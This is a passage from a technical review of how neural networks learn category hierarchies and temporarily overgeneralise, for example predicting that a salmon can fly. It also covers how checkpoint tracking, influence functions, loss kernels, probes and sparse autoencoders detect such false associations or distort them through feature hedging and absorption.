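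Inequality has the opposite effect after the plateau. The model then has to learn the remaining facts one person at a time, and the rarest people slow it down. In one run with 128,000 people, 8,000 "celebrities" appeared eight times as often as the rest. By calculation, the model read about 89 biographies of each celebrity and 11 of each other person. By the end, it correctly answered questions about the celebrities but only about half of those about the others.

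Training on a small group first and then on everyone equally gave the benefits of both. With 128,000 people, this schedule produced 95 percent accuracy. A model trained only on 83,000 of them learned nearly all of their attributes, but these were only 63 percent of the attributes in the full population.

Learning about individuals also made the model worse on people absent from its training data. Zucchet and colleagues tested it on 16,000 new names. During the plateau, the model gave the average answer for these people, which is the best possible guess. Soon after it began to learn individual facts, it gave false answers about them with high confidence, and its loss on them rose above that of a model without information about individuals.

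For the salmon, further training corrects an average that is wrong, but for an unseen person the average is the right answer and further training replaces it with a false one. Nothing in the data contradicts these false answers, so training does not directly remove them. The model was less confident about unseen people than about those in its training data, which could help in detecting such errors. Zucchet and colleagues leave open which people in the training data influence the answers about a new name, so the model may or may not be using facts about people with similar names.

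Within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (further training) on the new people, the model lost much of what it knew about the original population and learned little about the new one. Mixing in old biographies only partly helped. Attention patterns stayed stable, and the same loss occurred in a small network without attention, so the damage is probably in the layers that store the facts. More training on rare people from the original data did not cause this loss, and it raised accuracy on them from about 50 to nearly 70 percent.

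### Invented categories in real pretraining

In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model spreads a property through a category, which biographies without groups cannot show. They added invented facts to the ordinary training text of Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of open models with published checkpoints (copies saved partway through training). The models they tested had between 70 million and 7 billion parameters.

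The facts described eight entities with made-up names, arranged in a three-level tree. Siblings shared six made-up properties, entities in neighbouring pairs shared four, and the rest shared two. The categories did not appear in the text. One entity also had an extra property, and the text did not include whether its sibling had it. The researchers compared the probability the model gave this property for the sibling with the average for extra properties of more distant entities.

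While the models were learning the facts, they extended a property more strongly to the sibling than to entities in other categories. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties, so it depended on the category structure. After training, a clustering program recovered the whole tree from the internal representations of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, and nearly all of it from those of a small Pythia model. The program could not recover the tree this well before the researchers added the invented facts.

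Sobotka and colleagues present the representations as support for the theory of Saxe and colleagues. The representations match its prediction that entities with a closer common ancestor become more similar. The theory also predicts the order in which the levels of the hierarchy separate during training, but recovering a complete tree at the end does not test this order.

The model's extension of the property to the sibling is a category-based prediction. It differs from the salmon's illusory correlation because the text leaves open whether the sibling has the property, which makes extending it a reasonable guess. Researchers could test for the salmon's error with a small change to the design, by giving the sibling a different property in place of the extra one and tracking the probability the model assigns to the false property.

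The probability in this experiment rose and then fell, but it fell because the models forgot the invented facts, not because they learned to tell the siblings apart. After 5,000 steps, the researchers stopped adding those facts and continued training on ordinary text. Within a few hundred steps, the models lost both the facts and the tendency to extend them to siblings.

Models that had trained longer on ordinary text before the experiment generalised more strongly along the tree. Larger models generalised less strongly, although they learned the individual facts faster. The researchers suggest that a large model can store each fact separately before it needs categories. If so, larger models might also have weaker or briefer false beliefs about siblings. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because each model kept the learning rate of its original training run and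 all of them received the same amount of invented text, although larger models may need more.

When the same names were later regrouped, the models gradually lost the first set of categories but never learned the second as well as models that had not seen the first. Braun and colleagues found a similar difficulty in deep linear networks that had to swap two neighbouring items.

### Other evidence from checkpoints

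*The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) tracks how knowledge develops during the original training of Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents another network's activity as a sum of a few interpretable features. The features became active gradually and at different times for different subjects, which is a difference between fields of knowledge rather than between broad and narrow categories. Because the autoencoder learned its features from the final checkpoint, it could miss a false association that existed only earlier in training.

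In a related case from grammar, children sometimes say "Tom laughed me" before they learn that English does not allow it. In *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) checked models every 50 steps during training on conversations with children, and found that the models generally preferred the correct form.

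The studies that follow networks through training support the three findings to different degrees:

| Study | Broad-to-fine learning | Category-average prediction | False belief that rises and falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malashin and colleagues, photographs | Yes | Partly: most mistakes stay within the superclass | Suggested for mistakes as a whole |
| Zucchet and colleagues, biographies | Only from the whole population to individuals | Yes, for the whole population | Implied, but tiny for each wrong answer |
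| Sobotka and colleagues, invented categories | No test of the order of levels | Yes, for a property the text leaves open | No: the fall comes from forgetting |
| *The Birth of Knowledge*, features by subject | No test | No test | No test |

The prediction by Jones and McClelland's transformer that a pine has leaves is still closer to the salmon example than any of these results, but that transformer was trained on only 92 sentences.

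### Rare items and their commoner relatives

In the four-item table, every item appears equally often. Some animals appear in text far more often than others, which can make a category average more misleading. Suppose the canary appears nine times as often as the salmon. A network that cannot yet tell them apart minimises its squared error by predicting 0.9 for whether each can fly, instead of the 0.5 it would predict if they were equally common. Its false prediction for the salmon would be higher, and only one in ten examples of the two animals would lower it.

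Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe how a model given a question with several conditions may respond to the dominant one and neglect another, combining parts of different facts into a false answer. This can happen even if all the training text is true. The researchers trace part of the problem to unequal frequencies and interpret it as overgeneralisation from dominant patterns. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports the same effect in language models trained from scratch on artificial data, in which the researchers controlled how common each fact was.

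For the salmon, "animal" would be the dominant condition and "salmon" the neglected one. However, overshadowing requires only that one pattern be more common than another, and the two need not belong to the same category. A false answer about a rare item therefore does not by itself show that the model used a category average.

Rarity can also lead a model to invent claims when no related, more common concept is involved. *PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in their training text, and finds that they treat nonexistent concepts much like rare ones. False claims about nonexistent concepts resemble the confident answers about unseen people because in both cases the training data contain no correct answer to contradict them.

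### Broken airplanes in finished models

A model can also wrongly apply a category's typical property to members that are obvious exceptions. Airplanes are fast, and so are red airplanes, but an airplane with a broken engine is not. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) tested 199 pairs of a category and a property, from yellow lemons to national and gender stereotypes. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion.

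The researchers measured the probability a model gave to the word "fast" after different descriptions of airplanes, relative to its most probable word. "Fast" should be less likely after a description with a broken engine than after one with an irrelevant detail, such as the colour red. The models passed this comparison in only 45 to 58 percent of cases, about chance, and larger models were no more reliable. They were much better at applying the property "fast" to airplanes with irrelevant variations, where the pass rate rose from 71 percent in the smallest Pythia model to 96 percent in some of the larger ones.

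"Fast" should be more likely after "airplanes with broken engines are" than after "slow airplanes are", but the models' probabilities followed this order in only 10 to 24 percent of cases. This result is harder to interpret, because the models may be getting the facts wrong, or the word "slow" may simply make its opposite more likely as the next word.

To study the influence of training text, Mun and colleagues trained a model with 68 million parameters on children's stories to which they added two invented groups, the "valins", who are poor, and the "pezzdens", which are fast. They trained one version only on plain repetitions of these rules. It applied them to irrelevant variations 90 percent of the time, but when the context gave an extra reason for a property, it rated that property as more likely only 3 percent of the time. They trained another version only on exceptions. It rated the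 property lower in weakening contexts 97 percent of the time but applied it to irrelevant variations only 17 percent of the time, so it had largely lost the general rule.

A mixture of rules, examples, exceptions and explanatory contexts produced the best overall pass rate, but it was only 51 percent. These figures are averages over the last quarter of training, when a temporary error like the one about the salmon should already have faded. They cannot show whether the models relied on the category even more heavily earlier.

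## Detecting false associations from behaviour and training history

Testing a finished model can't reveal false associations that training has already removed, but the same test on a copy saved earlier in training could. With more access to the network, researchers can also determine when an error arose and what caused it.

| Test | What it needs | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance within categories | Predictions, training data and category labels | Two features vary together in the predictions but not in the data |
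| Predictions across checkpoints | Predictions from many saved copies | A false prediction rises and then falls |
| Mode attribution | Predictions for every item and feature | The modes that raise a false prediction are stronger than the mode that cancels it |
| Influence over time | Weights and gradients at many checkpoints | Training on one item makes another item's predictions worse |
| Loss kernel | Weights and gradients at one checkpoint | Inputs that depend on the same weights |

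### Covariance within categories

To test whether a network has learned a false association between two features, one can calculate their within-category covariance for the same items in both the training data and the network's predictions. Covariance that appears only in the predictions indicates a false association.

Such a coupling can arise because some items are more typical of their category than others. Saxe and colleagues define an item's typicality as its entry in the mode's item vector. This entry is a weighted sum of the item's features. A network that has learned only this mode predicts all of the category's features more strongly for more typical items.

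An example data set has two categories of 50 items and 25 features. Each feature is present with probability 0.8 in one category and 0.2 in the other, and the features are independent within each category. By calculation, a network that has learned only the strongest mode predicts roughly the same value for all 25 features of an item, equal to the share of them that the item has. An item with 22 features gets 0.88 for each, including the three it lacks, and an item with 18 gets 0.72. Within a category, the predictions for any two features therefore rise and fall together. Their covariance is about 0.0064, while the expected covariance between the features in the data is 0.

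A network that makes the same predictions for all members of a category adds no extra coupling between features within that category, but it also omits any real coupling. In the four-item example, when the prediction for "salmon can fly" peaks, the average within-category covariance of flying and swimming is −0.125 in the data but −0.001 in the predictions. The test should therefore check for missing couplings as well as added ones.

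Without category labels, only the total covariances are available. In the example with 25 features, these are 0.09 in the data and 0.096 in the predictions, a difference that is easy to miss.

Wrong labels can make the data appear to support a false coupling. If 10 percent of the labels in each category are wrong, two independent features have a covariance of 0.032 and a correlation of 0.17 within a label. Someone who only checks whether the data contain a coupling would attribute the network's false coupling to the data. Subtracting the data's covariance from that of the predictions still detects the false coupling, because the wrong labels add the same amount to both. Labels that are too broad have a similar effect because they mix subcategories.

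A singular value decomposition can sometimes recover missing categories. Saxe and colleagues hid three in a noisy table of 1,000 items and 1,600 features, and recovered them from the map that a deep linear network had learned. Whether this is possible for a given category depends on its coherence:

C = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

Here K_o and K_f are the numbers of items and features in the category, and N_o and N_f are the numbers in the whole table. A feature occurs with probability p inside the category and q outside it. The network does not learn the category at all if C is 1 or less. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, C is 1.26 for a category of 40 items and 40 features, and 0.63 for one of 20 items and 40 features.

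Taking the groups from the training data is safer than taking them from the network under test. If the network wrongly represents a whale as a fish, groups based on its representations will contain the same mistake.

The within-category test follows from theory, and the figures above are calculations. The studies that directly measured illusory correlations tracked single predictions instead of pairs of features.

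### Predictions across checkpoints

Tracking individual predictions requires no category labels. At every checkpoint, this method records the prediction for each property that an item lacks. It then flags any prediction whose peak is well above both its first and last values. With a margin of 0.2, it flags the eight strongest of the 16 errors in the four-item example, including "salmon can fly" and "oak can move".

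Checkpoints have to be close enough together to show a false association that rises and then falls. The prediction for "salmon can fly" is 0.16 at both time 2 and time 5, so checkpoints at only those times would show no change and miss the peak of 0.43 between them. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* used a newly trained copy of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, saved every 100 steps for the first 20,000, because Pythia's public checkpoints were too far apart between steps 1,000 and 10,000 for its purpose.

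A large model also has far too many possible predictions to track. With 1,000 items and 1,000 properties, there are a million prediction curves, and random fluctuations will make some rise and fall. Knowing the categories narrows the search to properties that an item lacks but its close relatives have.

A falling curve can result from forgetting rather than from the network learning to tell two items apart. In the experiment by Sobotka and colleagues, predictions about invented entities fell because the models forgot them. Checking the sibling's own property helps to distinguish the two cases. If the network is learning the difference between the canary and the salmon, its prediction that the canary flies should rise as its prediction that the salmon flies falls. If it is forgetting, both predictions should fall.

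The test misses false predictions that never decrease, such as those of a network with too few hidden units. Comparing the final predictions with the training data is enough to find these. The test can also miss a false coupling between two properties, which may remain after the visible errors in single predictions have gone.

This method has more direct evidence behind it than the others here. Saxe and colleagues, Rogers and McClelland, and Cao and colleagues all measured false predictions as training progressed, although only in small networks with known training data.

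### Which mode carries the error

A checkpoint curve shows when an error occurs but not which distinction the network is missing. To find out, one can split the prediction into the modes of the training data. If Ŷ is the network's full table of predictions, the strength with which the network expresses mode k is a_k = u_kᵀŶv_k. When the modes stay separate, as in the theory of deep linear networks, the error for feature m of item i is

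ŷ_mi − y_mi = Σ_k (a_k − s_k) u_mk v_ik

For "salmon can fly" at its peak, the calculation gives:

| Mode | Contribution to the prediction | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|
| All items | +0.25 | 0.00 |
| Animals against plants | +0.22 | −0.03 |
| Canary against salmon | −0.04 | +0.46 |
| Oak against rose | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Total | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The all-items and animal–plant modes raise the false prediction, but both are nearly correct. Almost all of the error comes from the canary–salmon mode, which the network has barely begun to learn. Suppressing the animal–plant mode would lower the false prediction, but it would also weaken correct ones such as "salmon can move".

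When modes have equal singular values, the split between them is arbitrary. The canary–salmon and oak–rose modes both have singular value 1, so a decomposition could instead return two mixtures of them, each with half of the error. Their combined contribution stays the same, so it is better to report one total for each group of equal singular values, or for each level of the hierarchy. Cao and colleagues extracted a component of the input-output map for each level in this way.

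In a nonlinear network, the predictions may also link one mode's item pattern with another mode's feature pattern. The quantities u_kᵀŶv_l for k ≠ l measure these links, and if they are large, the simple sum above leaves out part of the error. The method also needs a complete table of items and properties. For a language model, researchers would have to choose these, and a different choice would change the modes. Saxe and colleagues applied the decomposition to an actual illusory correlation, the one involving the salmon, but in a linear network that meets the theory's assumptions.

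### The influence of one example on another

Mode attribution finds the missing distinction, while an influence function estimates which training examples helped or hurt a prediction. The classical version estimates how the trained model would change if one example counted slightly more in the loss. Its formula requires inverting the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In neural networks this matrix usually has no inverse, because many changes to the parameters leave the loss the same.

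A Bayesian version avoids the inverse by sampling many sets of weights near a checkpoint. Each sampling step follows the gradient of the training loss, pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint and adds random noise. The influence of example i on a quantity φ is then

influence = −Cov(ℓ_i(w), φ(w))

where ℓ_i is the loss on example i and w is a sampled set of weights. Suppose φ is the loss on a second example. If changes to the weights tend to lower both losses together, more training on one example should help the other. A negative influence therefore means help, and a positive one means harm.

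In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) checked such estimates by retraining an image classifier on random subsets of its data. The estimates predicted the resulting losses about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the classical formula. They did worse than EK-FAC for a 14-million-parameter Pythia model during fine-tuning, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling a language model's weights. No firm rule exists for choosing the sampling settings.

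### How the dog helps and then harms the sparrow

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* applies this method throughout the training of its deep linear network, which has 50 hidden units and learns 15 features of eight living things. The researchers measured how the dog influences the other items in three ways:

- They estimated the covariance of losses under sampled weights at each checkpoint.
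- They derived a formula for how a change in the dog's weight alters the data's modes, and so the predictions at each moment.
- They retrained the network without the dog and compared the losses over time, a method known as leave-one-out.

All three showed a similar pattern. While the network learns to separate animals from plants, the dog helps it learn the sparrow and hinders it in learning the pine. Once it starts to separate mammals from birds, the dog hinders it in learning the sparrow too. The influence peaks around when the hidden representations of the two groups split.

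The researchers picked the sampling settings whose estimates correlated best with the retraining results, so the agreement is less independent than it looks. The formula is a separate check, although it approximates removing the dog by giving it 10 percent less weight.

The four-item network shows why influence changes sign. Each animal has its own input unit, so a training step on the canary affects the salmon only through the second weight table. To first order, the step lowers the salmon's squared error in proportion to (h_c·h_s)(e_c·e_s), where h is an animal's hidden activity, e is its list of seven errors, and the dots stand for sums of products. The two hidden activities stay similar, so the sign depends on the errors:

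e_c·e_s = (7/4)(1 − g_all)² + (3/4)(1 − g_animals–plants)² − (1/2)(1 − g_canary–salmon)²

Each g is the fraction of a mode learned so far. Early on, the positive terms dominate because the predictions for both animals need many of the same corrections, such as a higher value for "can move". In the worked example, the sign changes at about time 2.4, when the remaining corrections mostly distinguish the two animals. The canary does the most harm near time 3.4, when the false prediction for the salmon also peaks.

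However, a change in the sign of an item's influence does not by itself indicate an illusory correlation. Training on the canary raises the network's prediction that salmon can fly throughout training, because its prediction that the canary can fly is always too low. This training helps the salmon overall at first only because the gains on moving and other shared features outweigh the harm. The experiment with the dog measured the total loss on each item, so it tested the stages that produce illusory correlations, not the correlations themselves. Since φ can be any quantity, the same method could measure the dog's influence on a single false prediction, such as that the sparrow is a mammal.

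### Why influence peaks, and when data matter

The researchers explain the peaks with the law of total covariance, here applied to losses over sampled weights. Suppose that near a transition some sampled weights belong to an old solution U and others to a new solution V, with probabilities π_U and π_V. The covariance of two losses then includes a between-solution part:

π_U π_V (μ_i,U − μ_i,V)(μ_j,U − μ_j,V)

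Here μ is the average loss on an example under one solution. This part is largest when the two solutions are equally likely, and for the examples on which they differ most. The explanation treats training as Bayesian updating, and the researchers acknowledge that the theory still has a gap between this and gradient descent.

To test whether timing matters, they also removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time, with starting points 200 epochs apart. For the cat, removal was most harmful around epoch 3,000 and most helpful around epoch 6,000, matching the extremes of the measured influence. The critical time for the sparrow came earlier, as expected for an animal that shares only a broader category with the dog.

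This is stronger evidence than the covariances, because the researchers changed the training data and observed the effect. It also shows that a single leave-one-out run can miss effects that change during training, since early help and later harm may partly cancel. But they measured the loss only during each window, so the experiment does not show whether a brief removal has a lasting effect.

### Influence in language models

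The same researchers sorted the tokens (words, parts of words or symbols) in Pythia's training text by their role. At first, training on opening brackets helped the model learn closing brackets, and vice versa. This influence soon changed from positive to negative as the model learned to tell the two apart, much as it did for the dog and the sparrow.

They also studied induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. In the 14-million-parameter model they trained themselves, they measured influence on random sequences that repeat halfway through. Influence between repeated tokens strengthened suddenly as the attention heads that perform induction formed, but influence between tokens in the unrepeated halves did not.

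A further experiment changed the training of a transformer with 3 million parameters. The researchers multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during different windows of 500 steps:

| Steps with extra weight | Effect on induction |
|---|---|
| 0–500 and 1,000–1,500 | Delayed or disrupted it |
| 2,000–2,500 | Little change in when it formed |
| 4,000–4,500 and 5,000–5,500 | Sped it up |

Induction heads formed by about step 5,000 in the fastest runs and step 7,000 without the extra weight. All runs had the same initial parameters and data order, so the differences came from the timing.

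These results show that the value of training data depends on the stage of learning, but they do not identify a false association. The researchers did not check, for example, whether the model temporarily predicted a closing bracket where only an opening one could follow. The covariance estimates also come from Pythia-14M, the language model on which Kreer and colleagues found the method weaker than EK-FAC.

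### Inputs whose losses vary together

The covariance of losses can also show how a network groups its inputs, without distinguishing training examples from test examples. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) calculates this covariance for every pair of inputs and usually converts it to a correlation. If two inputs have a high correlation, small changes in the weights affect their losses in similar ways, which suggests that the network handles the inputs similarly.

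They first tried the method on a small transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97, with separate symbols for each task. If two tasks used entirely separate weights, the covariance between their losses would be zero. The measured covariances between the tasks were close to zero, while many within each task were much larger.

Adam and colleagues then applied the method to 10,000 ImageNet photographs and the image classifier Inception-v1. A photograph's 30 closest neighbours shared WordNet categories with it more often than expected by chance, even when the researchers excluded neighbours with the same label. Maps at successive checkpoints showed a split between animals and things by step 710, a cluster of dogs by step 1,388 and many smaller groups by step 3,290.

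The hierarchy depends partly on how the researchers sample the weights. Letting the weights move further from the checkpoint made neighbours match more often in colour, while keeping them closer made the WordNet categories more apparent. At some settings, noise in the output layer makes the losses of all photographs with the same label rise and fall together. The researchers could recover the labels perfectly even from an untrained network, so they excluded pairs with the same label.

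A high correlation in the kernel does not show that two inputs share a false association. The network's predictions for the canary and the salmon should depend on many of the same weights whether it correctly predicts that both move or wrongly predicts that both fly. Adam and colleagues likewise describe the kernel as a way to find related behaviour and suggest hypotheses, not to establish causes.

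Closely related items can even appear far apart. The researchers define the distance between two inputs as 1 minus their correlation, so inputs whose losses move in opposite directions are further apart than unrelated ones. In the eight-item network, training on the dog worsens predictions for the cat while the network is learning to separate them, so their correlation is negative. A map made then could place the two animals on opposite sides when a false association between them is most likely.

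The diagonal of the kernel, which measures how much the loss on a single input varies, may be more useful for finding exceptions. Adam and colleagues gave 1,000 random training photographs the wrong labels and trained the classifier until it had memorised them. The loss on these photographs varied about twice as much as on the others, and ranking photographs by this variance separated the two groups well (an area under the ROC curve of 0.958, where 0.5 is chance). A true exception, such as a pine without leaves, also forces a network to depart from a general pattern, so the loss on it might vary unusually too. The experiment did not test this, because it used only wrong labels.

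## Detecting false associations in internal features, and the errors the tools add

A network can represent two features separately in its hidden layers even when its predictions link them. Researchers look for this separation in the network's activations, the values of its hidden units for a given input, mostly using two tools. A probe is a classifier trained to detect a known feature from the activations, while a sparse autoencoder searches the activations for features without using labels. Both tools learn from examples, and if those examples are hierarchical, the tools can merge features that the network represents separately.

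### What a probe's success shows

A linear probe calculates v·z + b, where z is the list of activations, v is a list of weights and b is a constant. A positive result means the probe has detected the feature. Researchers fit the weights to examples with and without the feature, and often treat the direction of v as the network's own representation of the feature.

In the four-item network, a probe can detect flying perfectly even when the false prediction about the salmon peaks. The hidden activities of the canary and the salmon are then only 29 percent as far apart as they are at the end of training, but a probe can amplify the difference with large weights. It would succeed even before the network is trained, because 16 random hidden units are enough to tell four items apart. For the same reason, it could learn any labelling of the items.

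*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a control task that checks for this kind of memorisation in language models. Researchers assign random labels to words and train a second probe on them. If the second probe does as well as the original, the original's accuracy is weak evidence that it detects the concept.

Correlated features cause a different error. In the earlier data set, each feature is present in 80 percent of the items in one category and 20 percent of those in the other. A probe that detects only the category predicts each feature with 80 percent accuracy. Probes for two features could therefore point in the same direction even though the network represents the features separately.

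### Object probes that respond to backgrounds

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, found signs of this error in probes for 148 kinds of object, such as cars and dogs. They trained each probe on ResNet-50's activations for 50 photographs with the object and 50 without.

For each object, they then collected photographs that the probe had wrongly classified as containing it. They trained a second probe to separate these false positives from other photographs without the object. Although its training data contained no examples of the object, the second probe detected the object with an average accuracy of 74 percent, compared with 81 percent for the first. The directions of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, probes for sinks and toilets, which appear in similar scenes, had a similarity of 0.44.

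Some of this similarity is built in, because the first probe's own scores determined which photographs went into the second probe's training set. A false positive may also share real features with the object, as a cow does with a horse. The researchers obtained stronger evidence by replacing the backgrounds of the test photographs with random images. The table gives accuracy in percent, where 50 is chance:

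| Probe | Original backgrounds | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83 | 55 |
| Standard, ignoring position in the image | 85 | 57 |
| Trained on object outlines | 63 | 59 |
| Trained on object outlines, ignoring position | 73 | 61 |

Much of the standard probes' 28-percentage-point loss in accuracy probably came from relying on the background. The network itself may also handle pasted objects badly, but that would lower every probe's accuracy, and the probes trained on outlines lost only 4 and 12 points on the same images.

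The probes did capture part of their concepts. Shifting the activations in the direction of a dog probe raised the network's predictions for dog breeds about 70 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected for an irrelevant direction. More training examples made the standard probes more accurate but did not help probes calculated as the difference between two average activations, probably because one counterexample has little effect on an average.

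*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a similar example in a language model. The feature with the highest coefficient for sentiment was active in 87 of 100 prompts, but it responded almost identically to positive and negative film reviews. It reflected the style of film reviewing rather than the reviewer's opinion. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) points out another risk with probes restricted to a few neurons. The usual penalty for keeping most weights at zero selects arbitrarily among correlated neurons, so the neurons it leaves out may also carry the concept.

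### Why a narrow autoencoder merges features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a list of activations a as a sum of a few directions. Its encoder and decoder calculate

f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Here the W's are tables of weights, the b's are constants, and σ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU. Researchers call each entry of f a latent. Ideally, a latent is active when one feature is present, and its column in the decoder gives that feature's direction. Training minimises the squared difference between a and its reconstruction â, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps most latents at zero.

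An autoencoder with too few latents can mix several features into one latent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrated this with a single-latent autoencoder. The activations contained a parent feature and a child feature, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. The parent occurred in 25 percent of examples, and the child occurred only with the parent, in 20 percent of the parent's cases. The latent represented the parent but also absorbed part of the child. Its cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of its similarity with the parent, in both the encoder and the decoder.

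A short calculation reproduces this ratio. Suppose that the encoder and decoder share one direction of length 1, tilted by an angle θ from the parent towards the child, and that there are no constants. If the parent occurs alone with probability p and with the child with probability q, the expected squared error is

p sin²θ + q(1 − sin 2θ)

The expected squared error is lowest when tan 2θ = 2q/p. With p = 0.20 and q = 0.05, θ is about 13 degrees, and the latent's child component is 0.24 times its parent component. A latent that represents only the parent has a squared error of 0 when the parent occurs alone and 1 when the child is also present. Mixing in the child changes these errors to 0.05 and 0.55, which lowers the expected error from 0.050 to 0.038.

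The reconstruction contains 0.22 of the child when the child is absent and 0.28 when it is present. Both values are close to 0.2, the child's average among the parent's cases. Squared error has the same effect on a four-item network with only two hidden units, where the prediction for "salmon can fly" stays at one half.

A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent the child feature from mixing into the parent's latent, because the child occurs only with the parent and so never activates the latent in additional cases. When Chanin and colleagues let the child also occur in 10 percent of cases without the parent, a strong enough penalty removed the mixing. When the child was less common with the parent than without it, the latent took on a negative amount of the child, and the penalty again made no difference. In both cases, an autoencoder with two latents recovered the two features.

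Correlation through a shared category is enough to cause hedging. For two features from the data set with two categories, the same calculation gives a single latent that contains both in equal amounts, even though the features are independent within each category. Someone interpreting this latent could wrongly conclude that the network has one concept instead of two.

### When a specific feature hides a general one

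An autoencoder with enough latents for both parent and child features tends to make a different error, called feature absorption. For example, a latent for cities in the United States may fail to activate for New York because a latent for New York activates instead. The New York latent's decoder direction then combines the general feature with the specific one.

The sparsity penalty favors absorption. If parent and child each have strength 1, two separate latents need activations totaling 2, while a single latent in the combined direction needs only √2, or about 1.41, for the same reconstruction. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains that absorption turns a parent and child into mutually exclusive features. *Tree SAE* (2026) calls the resulting gaps in the parent latent blind spots. They could make it look as if the network does not treat New York as an American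 city.

| | Feature hedging | Feature absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty |
| Relation between features | Any correlation | Parent and child |
| Wider autoencoder | Less hedging | More absorption |
| Encoder and decoder | Both change in the same way | They change differently |

*HiPACE* (2026) instead describes hedging as a mismatch between encoder and decoder. It concludes that hedging cannot explain its results for Pythia-160M, where the encoder and decoder directions had a median cosine similarity of 0.94. But a high similarity does not rule out hedging if hedging changes both directions in the same way, as it did in the experiments by Chanin and colleagues.

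### Hedging in autoencoders for language models

The true features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues tested for hedging by making autoencoders wider. They added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, then trained both it and a copy without the additions on another 250 million tokens. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, its decoder direction should lose that part. The researchers measured how much the old latents differed between the two versions along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the amount expected for random directions.

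On Gemma-2-2b, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, hedging fell as the autoencoders got wider. It was much greater at 4,096 latents or fewer, and was still above zero at 65,536, the largest width tested. Separately, the researchers added one latent to an autoencoder with 8,192. The new latent responded to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an attribute used mainly to link such files. The pair fits the pattern of a specific feature mixed into a more general one.

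Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption by requiring small groups of latents to reconstruct the activations on their own, but the groups' small size makes them more prone to hedging. In an artificial example with three equally common child features, giving the small groups less weight in training made the two errors nearly cancel. When the child features had different frequencies, no single weight removed both errors for all of them.

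### A benchmark with known features

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated artificial activations from features they had chosen, so they could compare what an autoencoder learned with the true features. Each of the 16,384 features has its own direction in a 768-dimensional space, so the directions overlap slightly. Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees with three levels below the root. A child feature can occur only with its parent, and siblings never occur together. They also added random correlations between features. Each example contains 34 features on average.

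They trained five types of autoencoder, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million examples. They matched each latent to the feature with the closest direction and measured how well it detected that feature. The F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector, combines precision (the share of the latent's activations that are correct) with recall (the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects).

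| Autoencoder | How it limits active latents | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard L1 | Penalises the sum of activations | Best match to feature directions when feature strengths vary greatly |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest activations in a batch | Similar to JumpReLU |
| JumpReLU | Sets activations below a threshold to zero | Similar to BatchTopK |
| Matryoshka | Uses BatchTopK with nested groups of latents | Best F1, about 0.88, but poor reconstruction |
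| Matching Pursuit | Chooses latents one at a time | Best reconstruction, but poor feature detection |

Supervised probes reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. This score is not fully comparable with the autoencoders' score, because the probes had exact labels and the autoencoders did not, and the two scores may cover different features. It still shows that the activations contained information that the autoencoders failed to separate. The probes had 2 million labelled activations, whereas Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used only 100 photographs per probe.

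Good reconstruction did not guarantee that an autoencoder had separated the features. Stronger correlations generally improved reconstruction but slightly lowered F1, as expected if the autoencoders were mixing correlated features. The scores cannot be used to predict how often this mixing happens in a real language model, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to guess how strongly a real model's features are correlated and how deep their hierarchies are.

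### Nested features during training

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) followed features through the training of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M in *Features have life history. And we should care*. They trained separate sparse autoencoders at seven checkpoints and matched features that responded similarly to the same text. Unlike the single autoencoder in *The Birth of Knowledge*, this method can detect features that exist only early in training.

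Broad early features were the most likely to last. In the smaller model, 43 percent of the broadest quarter of features at step 1,000 survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6 percent of the narrowest quarter. The researchers identified 51 long-lasting features in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one, and most of them had appeared by step 1,000. They then looked for narrower features that were active mainly on the same tokens as a broader one. The share of active features in these nested groups grew from 31 to 64 percent in the smaller model and from 23 to 53 percent in the larger.

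This growth resembles how a deep linear network learns broad distinctions before finer ones, but most of the nested features are not related as category and subcategory. In 99.6 percent of the links, the two features shared fewer than half of the eight tokens that most strongly activated each. For example, a feature for sentence openings such as "Although" and "However" contained a feature for hashtags and function words. The study did not test whether an early feature wrongly combined two concepts.

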